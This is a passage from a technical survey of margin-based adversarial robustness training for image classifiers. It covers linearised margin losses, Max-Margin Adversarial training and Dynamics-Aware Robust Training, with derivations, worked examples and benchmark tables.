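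These ℓ2 guarantees are weak against the usual ℓ∞ attacker. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 distance of 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to about 1.95/255. Covering every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255 would need an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 and, with L = 1, a logit gap of about 2.5. No training image had a gap that large in the networks that Lai and colleagues examined.

The best ℓ∞ results come from other methods. AD-CERT, the distillation method of Melis and colleagues, combines a robust teacher with interval bound propagation. Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper limits for every value in the network and applies cross-entropy to the worst logit gaps those limits allow. Melis and colleagues compare AD-CERT with SortNet, a network built to have L = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

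| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified | SortNet, clean | SortNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 67.7% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% | 25.7% | 18.2% |

The Lipschitz network does better only at the largest perturbation budget, where both methods misclassify almost half of the unaltered images. Comparing AD-CERT with its own teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, shows most clearly how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for provable robustness. At 8/255 the teacher has 73.6 per cent clean accuracy, 19.9 points more than AD-CERT. At 2/255 the difference is 9.5 points. However, the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

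## Estimating the distance by linearisation: the large margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues

Lipschitz networks limit how fast the logits can change anywhere, which usually lowers clean accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues instead use the logits' rate of change at the training image. This estimates the input margin R without guaranteeing it, but it works with ordinary networks and puts a distance directly into the loss.

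### The linearised margin and its sign

For each wrong class j, let φ_j(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x) be the gap between the true logit and that class's logit. Close to x, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

φ_j(x + δ) ≈ φ_j(x) + δ · ∇φ_j(x)

The two classes tie where the right-hand side is zero. By the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers, the shortest δ that achieves this has length |φ_j(x)| / ‖∇φ_j(x)‖_q. Elsayed and colleagues keep the sign of the gap, so the linearised margin is

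R̃_j(x) = φ_j(x) / ‖∇φ_j(x)‖_q

and each wrong class contributes a penalty of max(0, γ − R̃_j(x)).

Because of the sign, the penalty for a misclassified image is γ plus its estimated distance to the boundary. With γ = 8/255, an image 5/255 from the boundary on the correct side has a penalty of 3/255, and one 3/255 away on the wrong side has a penalty of 11/255. The penalty falls steadily as a misclassified image approaches the boundary, crosses it and reaches a distance of γ on the correct side, so the same formula covers correct and incorrect predictions.

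### Combining the classes and layers

Elsayed and colleagues combine the penalties of the wrong classes by taking either their maximum or their sum. The maximum is the penalty for the class with the smallest R̃_j, which is the class whose boundary seems nearest if the image is correctly classified. The sum also includes the penalty for every other class whose boundary seems closer than γ.

Suppose one wrong class has a gap of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, while another has a gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 4. The linearised margins are 1 and 0.5. With γ = 2, the penalties are 1 and 1.5, so their maximum is 1.5 and their sum is 2.5. To save computation, Brooks and colleagues' version uses only the wrong class with the largest logit. On this image, that is the first class, so the penalty would be 1 and the nearer boundary would be ignored.

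The same loss can act on hidden layers. The features h at a chosen layer replace x in the formula, and the gradient is taken with respect to h. The formula then measures how far the features must move to change the label. Each layer needs its own γ because features can have any scale.

Training can increase this distance by scaling up the features, without moving the boundary in input space, as with the feature-space margin of Mousavi and colleagues. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) describes a remedy by An and colleagues, who required the middle layers to be contraction mappings, which never increase the distance between two points. The distance in feature space is then a lower bound on R, because the features cannot move farther than the input does.

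### The added cross-entropy

Elsayed and colleagues add cross-entropy to their large margin loss, which made training easier and faster. They give cross-entropy a weight of 1.0 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet. Reducing this weight to a tenth changes the balance between the two terms in the same way as multiplying λ by ten.

The signed margin already penalises mistakes but does not prioritise them. In a two-class problem, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to φ is about 150 times as large for an image with φ = −5 as for one with φ = 5, while the hinge has the same gradient with respect to R̃ for both images if R̃ is below γ for both.

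### Why the denominator stays constant

Let G be the gradient norm in the denominator, so that R̃ = φ/G for the chosen wrong class. The derivative of R̃ with respect to the parameters has two parts:

∇_θ R̃ = ∇_θ φ / G − φ ∇_θ G / G²

The first part comes from ordinary backpropagation. The second requires the derivative of a derivative, because G already contains the gradient of φ with respect to the input. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this by treating G as a constant during backpropagation, but recompute it at every training step. Brooks and colleagues attribute this choice to the amount of computation that second-order gradients require.

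Differentiating through the input gradients is computationally feasible in some settings. Yan and colleagues did so automatically with PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library. They also trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with their own margin term, both with and without this part of the derivative. The test error was 1.79 per cent without a margin term, 1.46 per cent with the simplified derivative and 0.90 per cent with the full one. These are errors on unaltered images, so they show that the omitted part matters for training but do not measure its effect on robustness.

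### How freezing rewards larger logits

Multiplying all the logits by s turns φ into sφ and G into sG, so R̃ does not change. The true derivative of R̃ with respect to s is therefore zero, as it should be, because rescaling moves no boundary. With G frozen at its current value, however, the derivative at s = 1 is

φ / G = R̃

This is positive for every correctly classified image. Suppose φ = 2 and G = 40, so that R̃ = 0.05. With G held at 40 during backpropagation, multiplying the logits by 1.1 appears to raise R̃ to 0.055. But at the next step G becomes 44, so R̃ is still 2.2/44 = 0.05. The margin loss has not improved, and its gradient still pushes the logits to grow.

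For misclassified images, R̃ is negative and the frozen gradient pushes towards smaller logits. The overall push towards larger logits therefore grows as the network classifies more images correctly.

This push weakens slowly. Suppose training changes only a scale factor s on the logits of one correctly classified image and treats G as constant at each step. The derivative of R̃ with respect to s is then R̃/s, so with small gradient steps s grows like the square root of training time. Under cross-entropy alone, it would grow only logarithmically. A penalty on large weights can stop the growth, and so can the hinge if R̃ reaches γ.

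The missing part of the derivative can also move the other parameters in the wrong direction. In the linear classifier example from the discussion of logit penalties, one pixel has value 0.5 and weight 1, and a hundred pixels have value 0.01 and weight 0. The input's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.5, and G, the sum of the absolute weights, is 1. When G is treated as a constant, the gradient of R̃ with respect to each weight is the pixel's value. Adding this gradient to the weights raises the first to 1.5 and each of the others to 0.01.

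| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap φ | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Sum of the absolute weights | 1 | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.304 |
| ℓ2 distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.506 |

A step meant to increase the ℓ∞ distance reduces it by almost 40 per cent, and smaller steps also reduce it. The ℓ2 distance rises slightly. For a linear classifier without a constant term, a frozen step cannot reduce the ℓ2 distance of the correctly classified image that produced it, because the step turns the weight vector towards that image. The simplification is therefore more harmful under ℓ∞, the norm that most robustness tests use.

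### Where the linear estimate fails

Even with an exact derivative, R̃ can be far from R if the slope changes between the image and the boundary. Suppose the input is a single number x and φ(x) = 1 − x², so the nearest boundary for a positive x is at 1.

| x | φ | Slope | Linearised margin | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | −0.02 | 50.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.2 | 4.95 | 0.9 |
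| 0.5 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −1.8 | 0.106 | 0.1 |

At x = 0.1 the estimate is 5.5 times too large. The function is almost flat there and gets steeper towards the boundary, but the formula assumes a constant slope. With γ = 1, the hinge would give this input no penalty, although its true distance is below the threshold.

Linearisation can also underestimate the distance. If φ(x) = exp(−x) − exp(−1), the boundary is again at x = 1. At x = 0 the slope is −1 and the estimate is only 0.63, because the function flattens between x = 0 and the boundary.

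Networks show both kinds of error. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, compared linearised margins with distances computed by a modified DeepFool that takes quarter-length steps and can move back after crossing the boundary. Mouton ran it for 100 steps on 500 training images for each of 20 networks, ten from each of two tasks in a benchmark.

The average linearised margin was too large for all ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the first task. In the second task it was nearly accurate, with small errors in both directions. For individual images, the estimate was good when the boundary was close and tended to get worse with distance, as in the table above. DeepFool's distances are upper bounds on the true distance, apart from a tiny numerical tolerance, so a linearised margin above them is too large.

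Mouton contrasts these results with earlier work on fully connected networks, in which the linear estimate was consistently much too small for images with larger margins. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) also argues for computing the distance directly, because it found that decision boundaries can be highly nonlinear even within a small region. So no fixed factor could correct the estimate for every network.

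The overestimates also let a network satisfy the loss without becoming more robust. With the full derivative, training can increase R̃ by flattening φ at the training images without moving the boundary. Freezing G removes the direct incentive to do this, because the gradient no longer includes the effect of shrinking G. The simplification therefore encourages rescaling but discourages this flattening, which is one form of gradient masking.

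### A threshold that may never take effect

When the estimated distance R̃ is below γ, the hinge penalty falls by one unit for each unit increase in R̃, however close the image is to the boundary. Suppose γ = 16/255, the estimates are exact, and a parameter change reduces one image's distance from 9/255 to 7/255 while increasing another's from 12/255 to 14/255. The total penalty stays the same, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can now change the first image's label.

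The threshold is supposed to limit such exchanges by removing distant images from the loss. In their appendix, Elsayed and colleagues give values of γ from 5,000 to 20,000 for CIFAR-10, while measured input distances are near 100. If both are on the same scale, the threshold is 50 to 200 times the typical distance. An image at distance 100 would add at least 4,900 to the loss, and doubling its distance would reduce this minimum only to 4,800.

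If pixel values run from 0 to 255, two CIFAR-10 images can be at most 255 × √3072, or about 14,100, apart in the ℓ2 norm. A threshold of 20,000 exceeds this maximum, so the pixel scale does not explain such large thresholds.

On these figures, the hinge is almost always active at the input layer. The penalty for each class is then a constant minus R̃, so minimising the loss increases the average linearised margin. If the loss takes the maximum over classes, it still uses the nearest estimated boundary for each image, but it gives no extra weight to the images closest to a boundary.

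Yan and colleagues tested how much this priority matters, again measuring clean error on MNIST. They used either a linear or an exponential penalty on the distance, and applied it to all correctly classified images or only to those with the smallest distances in the batch. They penalised misclassified images in every version.

| Correctly classified images that count | Linear penalty | Exponential penalty |
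|---|---|---|
| All | 2.26% | 0.94% |
| Only the nearest to the boundary | 1.28% | 0.90% |

Only the version that rewards the average distance linearly had a higher error than plain cross-entropy's 1.79 per cent. This version resembles the loss of Elsayed and colleagues with an unreachable threshold, although it estimates the distance differently. Either concentrating on the nearest images or using an exponential penalty was enough to bring the error below that of plain cross-entropy.

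### The original experiments

Elsayed and colleagues tested how well their loss handled adversarial attacks, small training sets and wrongly labelled training data. The attacks were either black-box, computed on another network, or white-box, computed from the tested network's own gradients. In a white-box test on ImageNet, their loss raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 33 to 44 per cent. They also report that it beat common baselines under adversarial perturbations by up to 21 per cent on MNIST and 14 per cent on CIFAR-10.

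Elsayed and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method and its iterated form as attacks. The one-step attack relies on the gradient at the original image, the same local information as the linearised margin, so it can miss an adversarial input within the budget when that gradient is misleading. Large logits, which the frozen denominator encourages, can also weaken both attacks by making the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. Black-box results are less affected by these problems because the perturbations are computed on another network, but such perturbations are often weaker than those computed on the tested network itself.

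The reported gains are therefore evidence of better resistance to these attacks, but the true robust accuracy may be much lower than reported. Brooks and colleagues later retested the loss under AutoAttack (see "Which design choices survive strong attacks").

The method's main attraction is that training takes little compute. If the loss includes only one wrong class, each training step needs one more backward pass for the input gradient, far less than the seven PGD rounds of Mądry and colleagues. But the advantage shrinks as the loss includes more classes. A full set of logit gradients takes ten backward passes with ten classes and 1,000 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the loss is practical on ImageNet only with a small subset of classes.

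### Related methods from the same period

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, start from the same ratio of gap to gradient but turn it into a true lower bound. They replace the gradient norm at x by the largest one within a radius r of x. The prediction then holds for every perturbation no longer than

min( r, min over j ≠ y of φ_j(x) / max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖∇φ_j(x′)‖_q )

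where x is correctly classified. The radius r must appear in the minimum because the gradient bound says nothing about points beyond it. A larger r covers more perturbations but can only increase the steepest slope, so they search for the best value.

In the example φ(x) = 1 − x² at x = 0.1, the steepest slope within distance r is 0.2 + 2r. The two parts of the minimum are equal at the guaranteed distance, r ≈ 0.66. The true distance is 0.9, and the linearised margin is 4.95.

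Finding the largest gradient norm is hard in a deep network. Hein and Andriushchenko derive an upper bound on it for networks with one hidden layer and note that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. For their networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this local bound gave guarantees that were on average about 1.4 to 8 times as large as those from a single Lipschitz bound for the whole input space.

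Their training loss is simpler than the guarantee. It adds the squared gradient norms to cross-entropy instead of dividing by them:

L = CE(x, y) + (λ/K²) Σ_{l,m} ‖∇z_l(x) − ∇z_m(x)‖₂²

The sum runs over all pairs of classes. Doubling the logits quadruples this term, so it counteracts cross-entropy's reward for scaling them up. The term's full derivative has a closed form for their networks, so no part of the term has to be held constant. However, the term has no threshold and does not depend on the gap, so it penalises a steep slope equally at any distance from the boundary. It also uses the gradient only at the training image, where the gradient in the example above is much smaller than at the boundary.

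Hein and Andriushchenko report that this regularisation increased both the guaranteed distances and the size of the perturbations their attack needed, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

Matyasko and Chau (2017), in *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning*, propose an objective based on the geometric margin, the distance to the decision boundary. They present it as generalising the SVM to deep networks and show that it is equivalent to robust optimisation, which minimises the network's loss under the worst permitted perturbation. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 examine both robustness and overfitting. They prefer this objective to adding adversarial examples to the training data because training on such examples does not prepare a network for changes in the attack.

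*Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* describes Elsayed and colleagues' method as essentially a simplified, efficient version of Yan and colleagues' method. Yan and colleagues run DeepFool for up to six steps during training, use the length of the total perturbation as the distance, and differentiate through all the steps. They use the exponential penalty described above instead of the hinge.

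Iteration does not always correct the linear estimate, because DeepFool stops once the label changes, even if it has overshot the boundary. For φ(x) = 1 − x², its first step goes from x = 0.1 to x = 5.05, so its estimate is still 4.95. In one dimension, iteration does correct an underestimate, because the first step ends before the boundary and DeepFool continues.

On MNIST, the method of Yan and colleagues raised the average DeepFool distance of test images from 0.76 to 1.90 in a fully connected network, and from 1.07 to 2.21 in a small convolutional one. The training loss uses the same kind of attack that produced these figures. DeepFool gives upper bounds on the true distances, and training against it may have loosened those bounds.

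## Training at the closest boundary point: Max-Margin Adversarial training

The linearised margin fails when the slope of φ changes between the image and the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues' Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training avoids this estimate by searching for the closest boundary point and taking a training step on the cross-entropy loss there. This step increases the input margin R and does not require differentiating through the search.

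### Why the loss at the boundary controls the distance

Ding and colleagues use the term "shortest successful perturbation" for the smallest change δ* that moves an input x to the decision boundary. Its length is R, and the closest boundary point is x̂ = x + δ*, where the true class ties with another class. If a training step breaks the tie in favour of the true class, x̂ is then on the correct side, so the boundary must have moved past it, away from x.

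To find the rate, write φ(x, θ) for the logit margin, and suppose a training step changes the parameters by a small amount h. The closest boundary point then moves by some small u. It is still on the boundary, so the two effects on φ must cancel:

∇_x φ · u + ∇_θ φ · h = 0

with both gradients taken at x̂. Because x̂ is the closest point, the length of the perturbation must grow fastest in exactly the direction in which φ falls fastest. Otherwise, sliding along the boundary would shorten the perturbation. For the ℓ2 norm, this means that the line from x to x̂ meets the boundary at a right angle. In symbols, for some μ > 0,

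∇_δ ‖δ*‖ = −μ ∇_x φ

The change in R is ∇_δ ‖δ*‖ · u, which equals −μ ∇_x φ · u and therefore μ ∇_θ φ · h. The margin gradient is

∇_θ R = μ ∇_θ φ(x̂, θ)

So a step that raises φ at x̂, with x̂ held fixed, also raises R. (The constant printed in Ding and colleagues' proposition lacks a minus sign, but their algorithm moves the parameters in the right direction.) MMA leaves out the factor μ, which differs between images. Later work disputes this omission (see "Following the margin gradient and favouring small margins").

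Elsayed and colleagues also hold the gradient norm in their denominator constant during backpropagation, which discards part of the derivative. Holding x̂ fixed does not, because the formula already accounts for the movement of the closest point. Rescaling the logits also does not falsely increase the margin, because φ is zero at x̂ and stays zero when every logit is multiplied by ten.

### What the proof assumes

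The derivation requires x̂ to move smoothly as the parameters change. To ensure this, Ding and colleagues assume that the norm and φ have continuous second derivatives near δ*, and that a matrix built from these derivatives is invertible. The matrix is not invertible if, for example, the boundary is a circle centred on x. Every point on the circle is then equally close to x, so a tiny parameter change can move the closest point to the opposite side.

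Common settings violate the first condition. The ℓ∞ norm has no derivative where two entries of δ tie for the largest absolute value, and such ties are typical of ℓ∞ attacks. Xu and colleagues later proved a version of the formula that includes ℓ∞. ReLU networks are also a problem because their slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

For such networks, Ding and colleagues give a weaker result. Lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation still increases the margin, but there is no formula for the rate. The argument is simple when x̂ is the only boundary point at distance R and the step raises φ at and around x̂. Before the step, φ is zero at x̂ and positive everywhere else within distance R of x. The step makes φ positive at x̂, and if it is small enough, φ stays positive at all the other points, so the nearest boundary point is now farther away than R.

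When x̂ is not unique, moving only one of the closest boundary points away from the input does not increase R. For φ(x) = 1 − x² and an input at 0, the boundary points −1 and 1 are equally close. Pushing the point at 1 out to 1.2 leaves R at 1, because the point at −1 has not moved. The next search would find the point at −1, so training can still make progress by alternating between the two.

### Replacing the logit margin with cross-entropy

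To avoid the jumps in the gradient of φ, Ding and colleagues switch to the soft logit margin Φ with β = 1, whose boundary never lies farther away than the exact one. Differentiating CE = log(1 + exp(−Φ)) gives

∇_θ CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇_θ Φ

The two gradients lie along the same line, so a step that lowers cross-entropy on an input also raises Φ. On the soft boundary, p_y is exactly one half, so the factor relating the gradients is one half for every image. The same relation holds for gradients with respect to the input, so an attack on cross-entropy moves the pixels in the same direction as an attack on Φ. MMA can therefore use cross-entropy for both the attack and the training step.

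The loss at the boundary therefore does not measure progress. On the soft boundary, cross-entropy equals log 2, or about 0.69, whether the image is 2/255 or 20/255 away. As training moves the boundary outwards, the next search finds a new point with the same loss. Only the gradient shows how to increase the distance.

### Finding the boundary by PGD and bisection

The search, Adaptive Norm PGD (AN-PGD), first finds a promising direction and then looks for the boundary along it.

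1. Run PGD on cross-entropy with a budget chosen for this image, usually the distance found when training last used it.
2. If the label changes, the boundary lies somewhere between x and the attacked image. If the label stays the same, extend the perturbation in the same direction up to a maximum length.
3. Bisect along this line. Test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change of label, and repeat.
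4. Return the crossing point and store its distance as the budget for the next search.

Suppose the stored distance is 6/255 and PGD changes the label. Bisection first tests half the perturbation, 3/255. If the label is unchanged there, it tests 4.5/255, and so on. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within 0.006/255, and each needs only a forward pass. Most of the computation therefore goes into PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training.

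Unlike DeepFool, AN-PGD uses bisection to return to the boundary after crossing it. For φ(x) = 1 − x² and x = 0.1, where the linearised margin is 4.95, bisection would find the true distance of 0.9. In many dimensions, the distance found can still be too large, because PGD looks for the direction in which the loss is highest at a given length, and the boundary may be closer in another direction. Storing the distance helps because the highest-loss direction is also the direction to the closest boundary point when PGD's budget equals R and PGD finds the true maximum.

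An error in the search can misdirect training as well as give a wrong margin. If AN-PGD returns a boundary point that is not even locally the closest, the training step moves the boundary away from the input at that point and may not move the nearest part.

### The combined loss

Ding and colleagues start from the hinge max(0, γ − R) for correctly classified images and cross-entropy for the rest. Increasing R by a gradient step amounts to lowering cross-entropy at x̂, which turns this objective into the MMA loss:

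- A correctly classified image with R below γ contributes CE(x̂, y).
- A correctly classified image with R above γ contributes nothing.
- A misclassified image contributes CE(x, y), the ordinary loss on the unaltered image.

The final training loss adds clean cross-entropy on every image:

L = ⅓ · CE on all the original images + ⅔ · MMA loss

This corresponds to λ = 2 in the general hybrid loss. That value is far below those Brooks and colleagues used for distance-based margin terms, because both parts of the MMA loss are cross-entropies and have the same scale.

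The table shows how fast this loss falls as the logit gap rises, for two classes and γ = 32/255. It treats the gap at the image and the gap at its closest boundary point separately.

| Image | Gap at the image | Gap at the boundary point |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, φ = −5 | 0.993 | not used |
| Correct, φ = 5, R = 5/255 | 0.002 | 0.333 |
| Correct, φ = 5, R = 40/255 | 0.002 | not used |

MMA gives the second image about 150 times the influence that the clean cross-entropy term alone would. This extra influence disappears once R exceeds γ.

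The clean term is useful even though the MMA loss already contains cross-entropy for misclassified images. When Ding and colleagues trained on the MMA loss alone, the loss surface around the images became so flat that PGD had trouble finding δ*, which made training unstable.

The two-class case suggests a reason. At the boundary, both classes have probability one half whatever the scale of the logits, so the MMA loss on correctly classified images is the same for very small logits as for large ones. Suppose training shrinks all logits a hundredfold, taking an image from φ = 5 to φ = 0.05. R is unchanged, but the probability of the true class falls from 0.993 to 0.512. Before the shrinking, cross-entropy rose from 0.007 at the image to 0.693 at the boundary. Now it rises only from 0.668 to 0.693. The clean term prevents this by rewarding a high probability on the original image. Since the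 probability must still be one half at the boundary, the loss has to rise noticeably between the image and the boundary.

### Adversarial training as margin maximisation

Ordinary adversarial training differs from MMA mainly in that it perturbs every image by a fixed ε, while MMA perturbs each image by its own distance R to the decision boundary. If ε equals R, the two methods train on the same point, because the gap φ within distance R of the image is lowest at the closest boundary point.

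Ding and colleagues prove what happens when ε and R differ. Let c be the lowest gap φ within distance ε of an image, and let D be the distance from the image to the nearest point where the gap is c or less. Before a training step, D is at most ε. If the step reduces the worst-case loss, every point within ε now has a gap above c, so D is now greater than ε. A successful step of adversarial training therefore always increases D. What this means for R depends on ε:

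- **If ε equals R,** the worst gap c is zero. D is then R itself, so R increases.
- **If ε is smaller than R,** c is positive. The gap has to fall to c before it can fall to zero, so D is a lower bound on R. Training raises this lower bound.
- **If ε is larger than R,** c is usually negative. The gap reaches zero before it reaches c, so D is an upper bound on R. Training raises this upper bound.

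The theorem applies to the logit margin, but the same argument works for cross-entropy with the soft margin, because cross-entropy always falls as Φ rises.

Raising a bound on R does not necessarily raise R. In the second case R may shrink, for example from 20/255 to 10/255 when ε is 8/255. But it can't fall to ε or below, because the lower bound is now above ε, so an attacker with budget ε still fails on this image. The third case offers no such protection, because R can fall to zero while its upper bound rises.

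### When the loss falls and the margin shrinks

A one-dimensional example makes the third case concrete. The training input is at 0, and training can change only one parameter, θ, in the logit margin

φ(t) = (1 − 0.6θ) − (2 − θ) t

For every θ this is a straight line through the point where t = 0.6 and φ = −0.2, and changing θ rotates the line around that point. The attacker's budget is ε = 1. When θ is below 2, the gap is lowest at t = 1, so adversarial training uses the loss there.

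| θ | Gap at the input | Margin R | Gap at t = 1 | Loss at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6 | 0.53 | −1.4 | 1.620 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −1.0 | 1.313 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.6 | 1.037 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.4 | 0.913 |
| 2 | −0.2 | misclassified | −0.2 | 0.798 |

Starting from θ = 0, adversarial training increases θ because this lowers the loss at t = 1. Each step brings the boundary closer to the input, until the classifier mislabels the input itself. The worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 2, where the gap is −0.2 for every t and the output no longer depends on the input.

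MMA would instead use the boundary point, which is at t = 0.5 when θ = 0. Raising θ by one unit reduces the gap there by 0.1, so MMA lowers θ. At θ = −1, the margin has grown to 0.53, although the loss at t = 1 is higher than at the start. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 would also have lowered θ.

### Why a large fixed budget can make training collapse

Ding and colleagues observed such a collapse on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ adversarial training with ε = 24/255, accuracy ended up at about 10 per cent, no better than always predicting the same one of the ten classes. When they raised ε gradually to 24/255 during training, the network learned to classify images.

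The theorem offers an explanation. At the start of training, most images have margins far below 24/255, so training with ε fixed at that value raises only an upper bound on R. If ε increases gradually, it is small while the margins are small and can grow with them. For more of the images, ε is then close to R or below it, so lowering the worst-case loss increases R or at least a lower bound on it.

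Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, reach a similar conclusion from the shape of the loss. They prove that for a linear classifier with three or more classes, setting all the weights to zero minimises the worst-case loss once ε is large enough, which makes the classifier constant.

A two-class example from the paper shows why. It has a single training input x = 1 and the gap φ = wx. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can lower x to 0.4, so a larger positive w still reduces the worst-case loss. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can lower x to −0.2, so every positive w gives a negative worst-case gap. Every negative w does too, because it misclassifies even the original input. The worst-case loss is therefore lowest at w = 0, where it equals log 2.

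The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks. But deep networks start with parameters close to zero, and Liu and colleagues found in their experiments that a larger ε made it harder for training to leave this region. Some networks became constant classifiers.

They also identify a difficulty that does not depend on the starting point. A tiny change in the parameters can make the worst-case input jump from one place to another, and the training gradient jumps with it. A larger ε allows longer jumps, so gradients vary more between nearby parameter values and gradient descent converges more slowly. MMA only partly avoids this problem. Its closest boundary point can also jump, but its perturbations are short for images with small margins.

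A schedule for ε may provide some of MMA's benefit without searching for the boundary. Liu and colleagues propose a cyclic schedule with a warm-up, in which ε starts small. They report higher robust accuracy than with a constant ε and less sensitivity to the learning rate, with no extra computation. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) gives each image its own perturbation strength, up to a ceiling that the schedule sets for all images. The paper argues that a constant ceiling of 8/255 can distort the boundary in the first epochs, when the network cannot yet resist even the weakest perturbations, and may limit further gains in the last ones.

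A schedule alone still gives every image the same ε at any one time. Suppose the schedule has reached 12/255, and two images have margins of 2/255 and 20/255. That ε is too large for the first image and too small for the second. MMA would perturb each image by its own margin.

### Did MMA leave fewer tiny margins?

If a large ε raises only an upper bound on the margin for images near the boundary, adversarial training should leave many of them with very small margins. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm. They compared a network trained by PGD with ε = 2.5 and an MMA network with γ = 3.0, using the DDN attack to measure the margins of 500 training images. The margin was below 0.05 for 37.8 per cent of the images under PGD training and for 20.4 per cent under MMA.

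The difference is far too large to be sampling error with 500 images, and its direction fits the theory. But the comparison favours MMA in one respect, because ε = 2.5 is five times the usual ℓ2 budget, and the theorem predicts problems at large budgets. The figures also combine misclassified images, which have a margin of zero here, with images very close to the boundary.

It is also unclear how much these images matter for robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) used ordinary adversarial training with ε = 8/255 and identified the correctly classified images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could flip. Reducing the training perturbation for these images to 0.8/255 or zero made little difference to final robustness, while the same reduction for all other images lowered robustness substantially.

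This result supports part of MMA's design, since MMA also uses very small perturbations for images near the boundary and larger ones for the rest. But it is also a reason to be cautious about measuring success by the number of tiny margins. An image whose margin grows from 0.5/255 to 3/255 has left the group near the boundary but still fails a test at 8/255. Most of the robust accuracy at that budget must come from images whose margins can grow beyond 8/255.

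Some methods still give each image its own budget, and some of these set it without a search. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks the images by the network's confidence and sets each budget from the rank, instead of using 8/255 for all. This needs much less computation than AN-PGD, but confidence depends on the logits and can be a poor guide to an image's distance from the decision boundary.

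### Robust accuracy in the original tests

The main ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 use an attack budget of 8/255. The MMA network trained with γ = 32/255 has a clean accuracy of 84.36 per cent. Ding and colleagues trained a second network with the same settings but a different random seed.

| Training method | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 46.47% |
| MMA, γ = 32/255, first run | 47.18% |
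| MMA, γ = 32/255, second run | 45.95% |
| TRADES | 52.92% |

MMA's first run beats ordinary adversarial training by 0.7 points and its second trails it by 0.5, so the two methods are about equal at this budget, even though MMA did not use a training ε matched to the test. TRADES, the best method in the comparison, is 5.7 points ahead of the better MMA run.

These figures come from a set of attacks that was demanding for the time. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attacks on it failed, each based on PGD with 100 steps. Some attacks were white-box, and the rest were black-box transfers from other networks. They used either cross-entropy or the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, an older loss based on the gap between logits.

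Under white-box attacks alone, MMA's robust accuracy was 50.20 per cent. Transfer attacks, which are computed on other networks, broke another 3 per cent of the images. The white-box attacks therefore missed some adversarial inputs within the budget, even though they used the network's own gradients. This is a sign of mild gradient masking or of a search that was too weak.

Ding and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients without backpropagation, from the network's outputs at random nearby points. They used only 100 images, so a robust accuracy near 50 per cent has a statistical uncertainty of about ten points either way, too much to rule out a moderate overestimate. They did not use AutoAttack, which later gave MMA a lower score.

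## Following the margin gradient and favouring small margins: Dynamics-Aware Robust Training

MMA moves the decision boundary away from each image at its closest boundary point, but it omits the factor μ that converts a change in φ there into a change in R. It also doesn't control how a training step that increases one image's margin affects the margins of the others. Xu and colleagues address both problems in Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which computes the margin gradient exactly and penalises small margins more than large ones.

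### The speed of the decision boundary

Xu and colleagues treat training as a continuous process in which the parameters θ change smoothly with time t, at a rate θ′. The speed of the decision boundary relative to a correctly classified input x is the rate at which its margin changes:

s(x) = dR(x)/dt

The speed is positive when the boundary moves away from x and negative when it approaches. At any moment, each input has its own speed. It has a closed form, with both gradients taken at the closest boundary point x̂:

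s(x) = ∇_θ φ(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖_q

As in the derivation for MMA, φ remains zero at x̂ as the boundary moves, so the two effects on φ cancel:

∇_x φ · x̂′ + ∇_θ φ · θ′ = 0

For the ℓ2 norm, the line from x to x̂ meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction is −∇_x φ/‖∇_x φ‖₂. The margin's rate of growth is the rate x̂ moves in this direction, which is −∇_x φ · x̂′/‖∇_x φ‖₂. Replacing −∇_x φ · x̂′ with ∇_θ φ · θ′ gives the formula.

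The ℓ∞ norm needs a separate argument because it has no derivative where several entries tie for the largest. Let g be ∇_x φ at x̂. Wherever g_k is non-zero, the k-th entry of x̂ − x must have size R and the opposite sign to g_k. Otherwise, the attacker could push φ below zero by changing that entry without exceeding R, then shorten the whole perturbation. So as R grows, these entries all move at the same rate, each against the sign of its g_k, which gives g · x̂′ = −R′‖g‖₁. Substituting this into the cancellation equation gives the formula with q = 1.

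Like the proof for MMA, both arguments assume that φ is smooth near x̂ and that x̂ moves smoothly.

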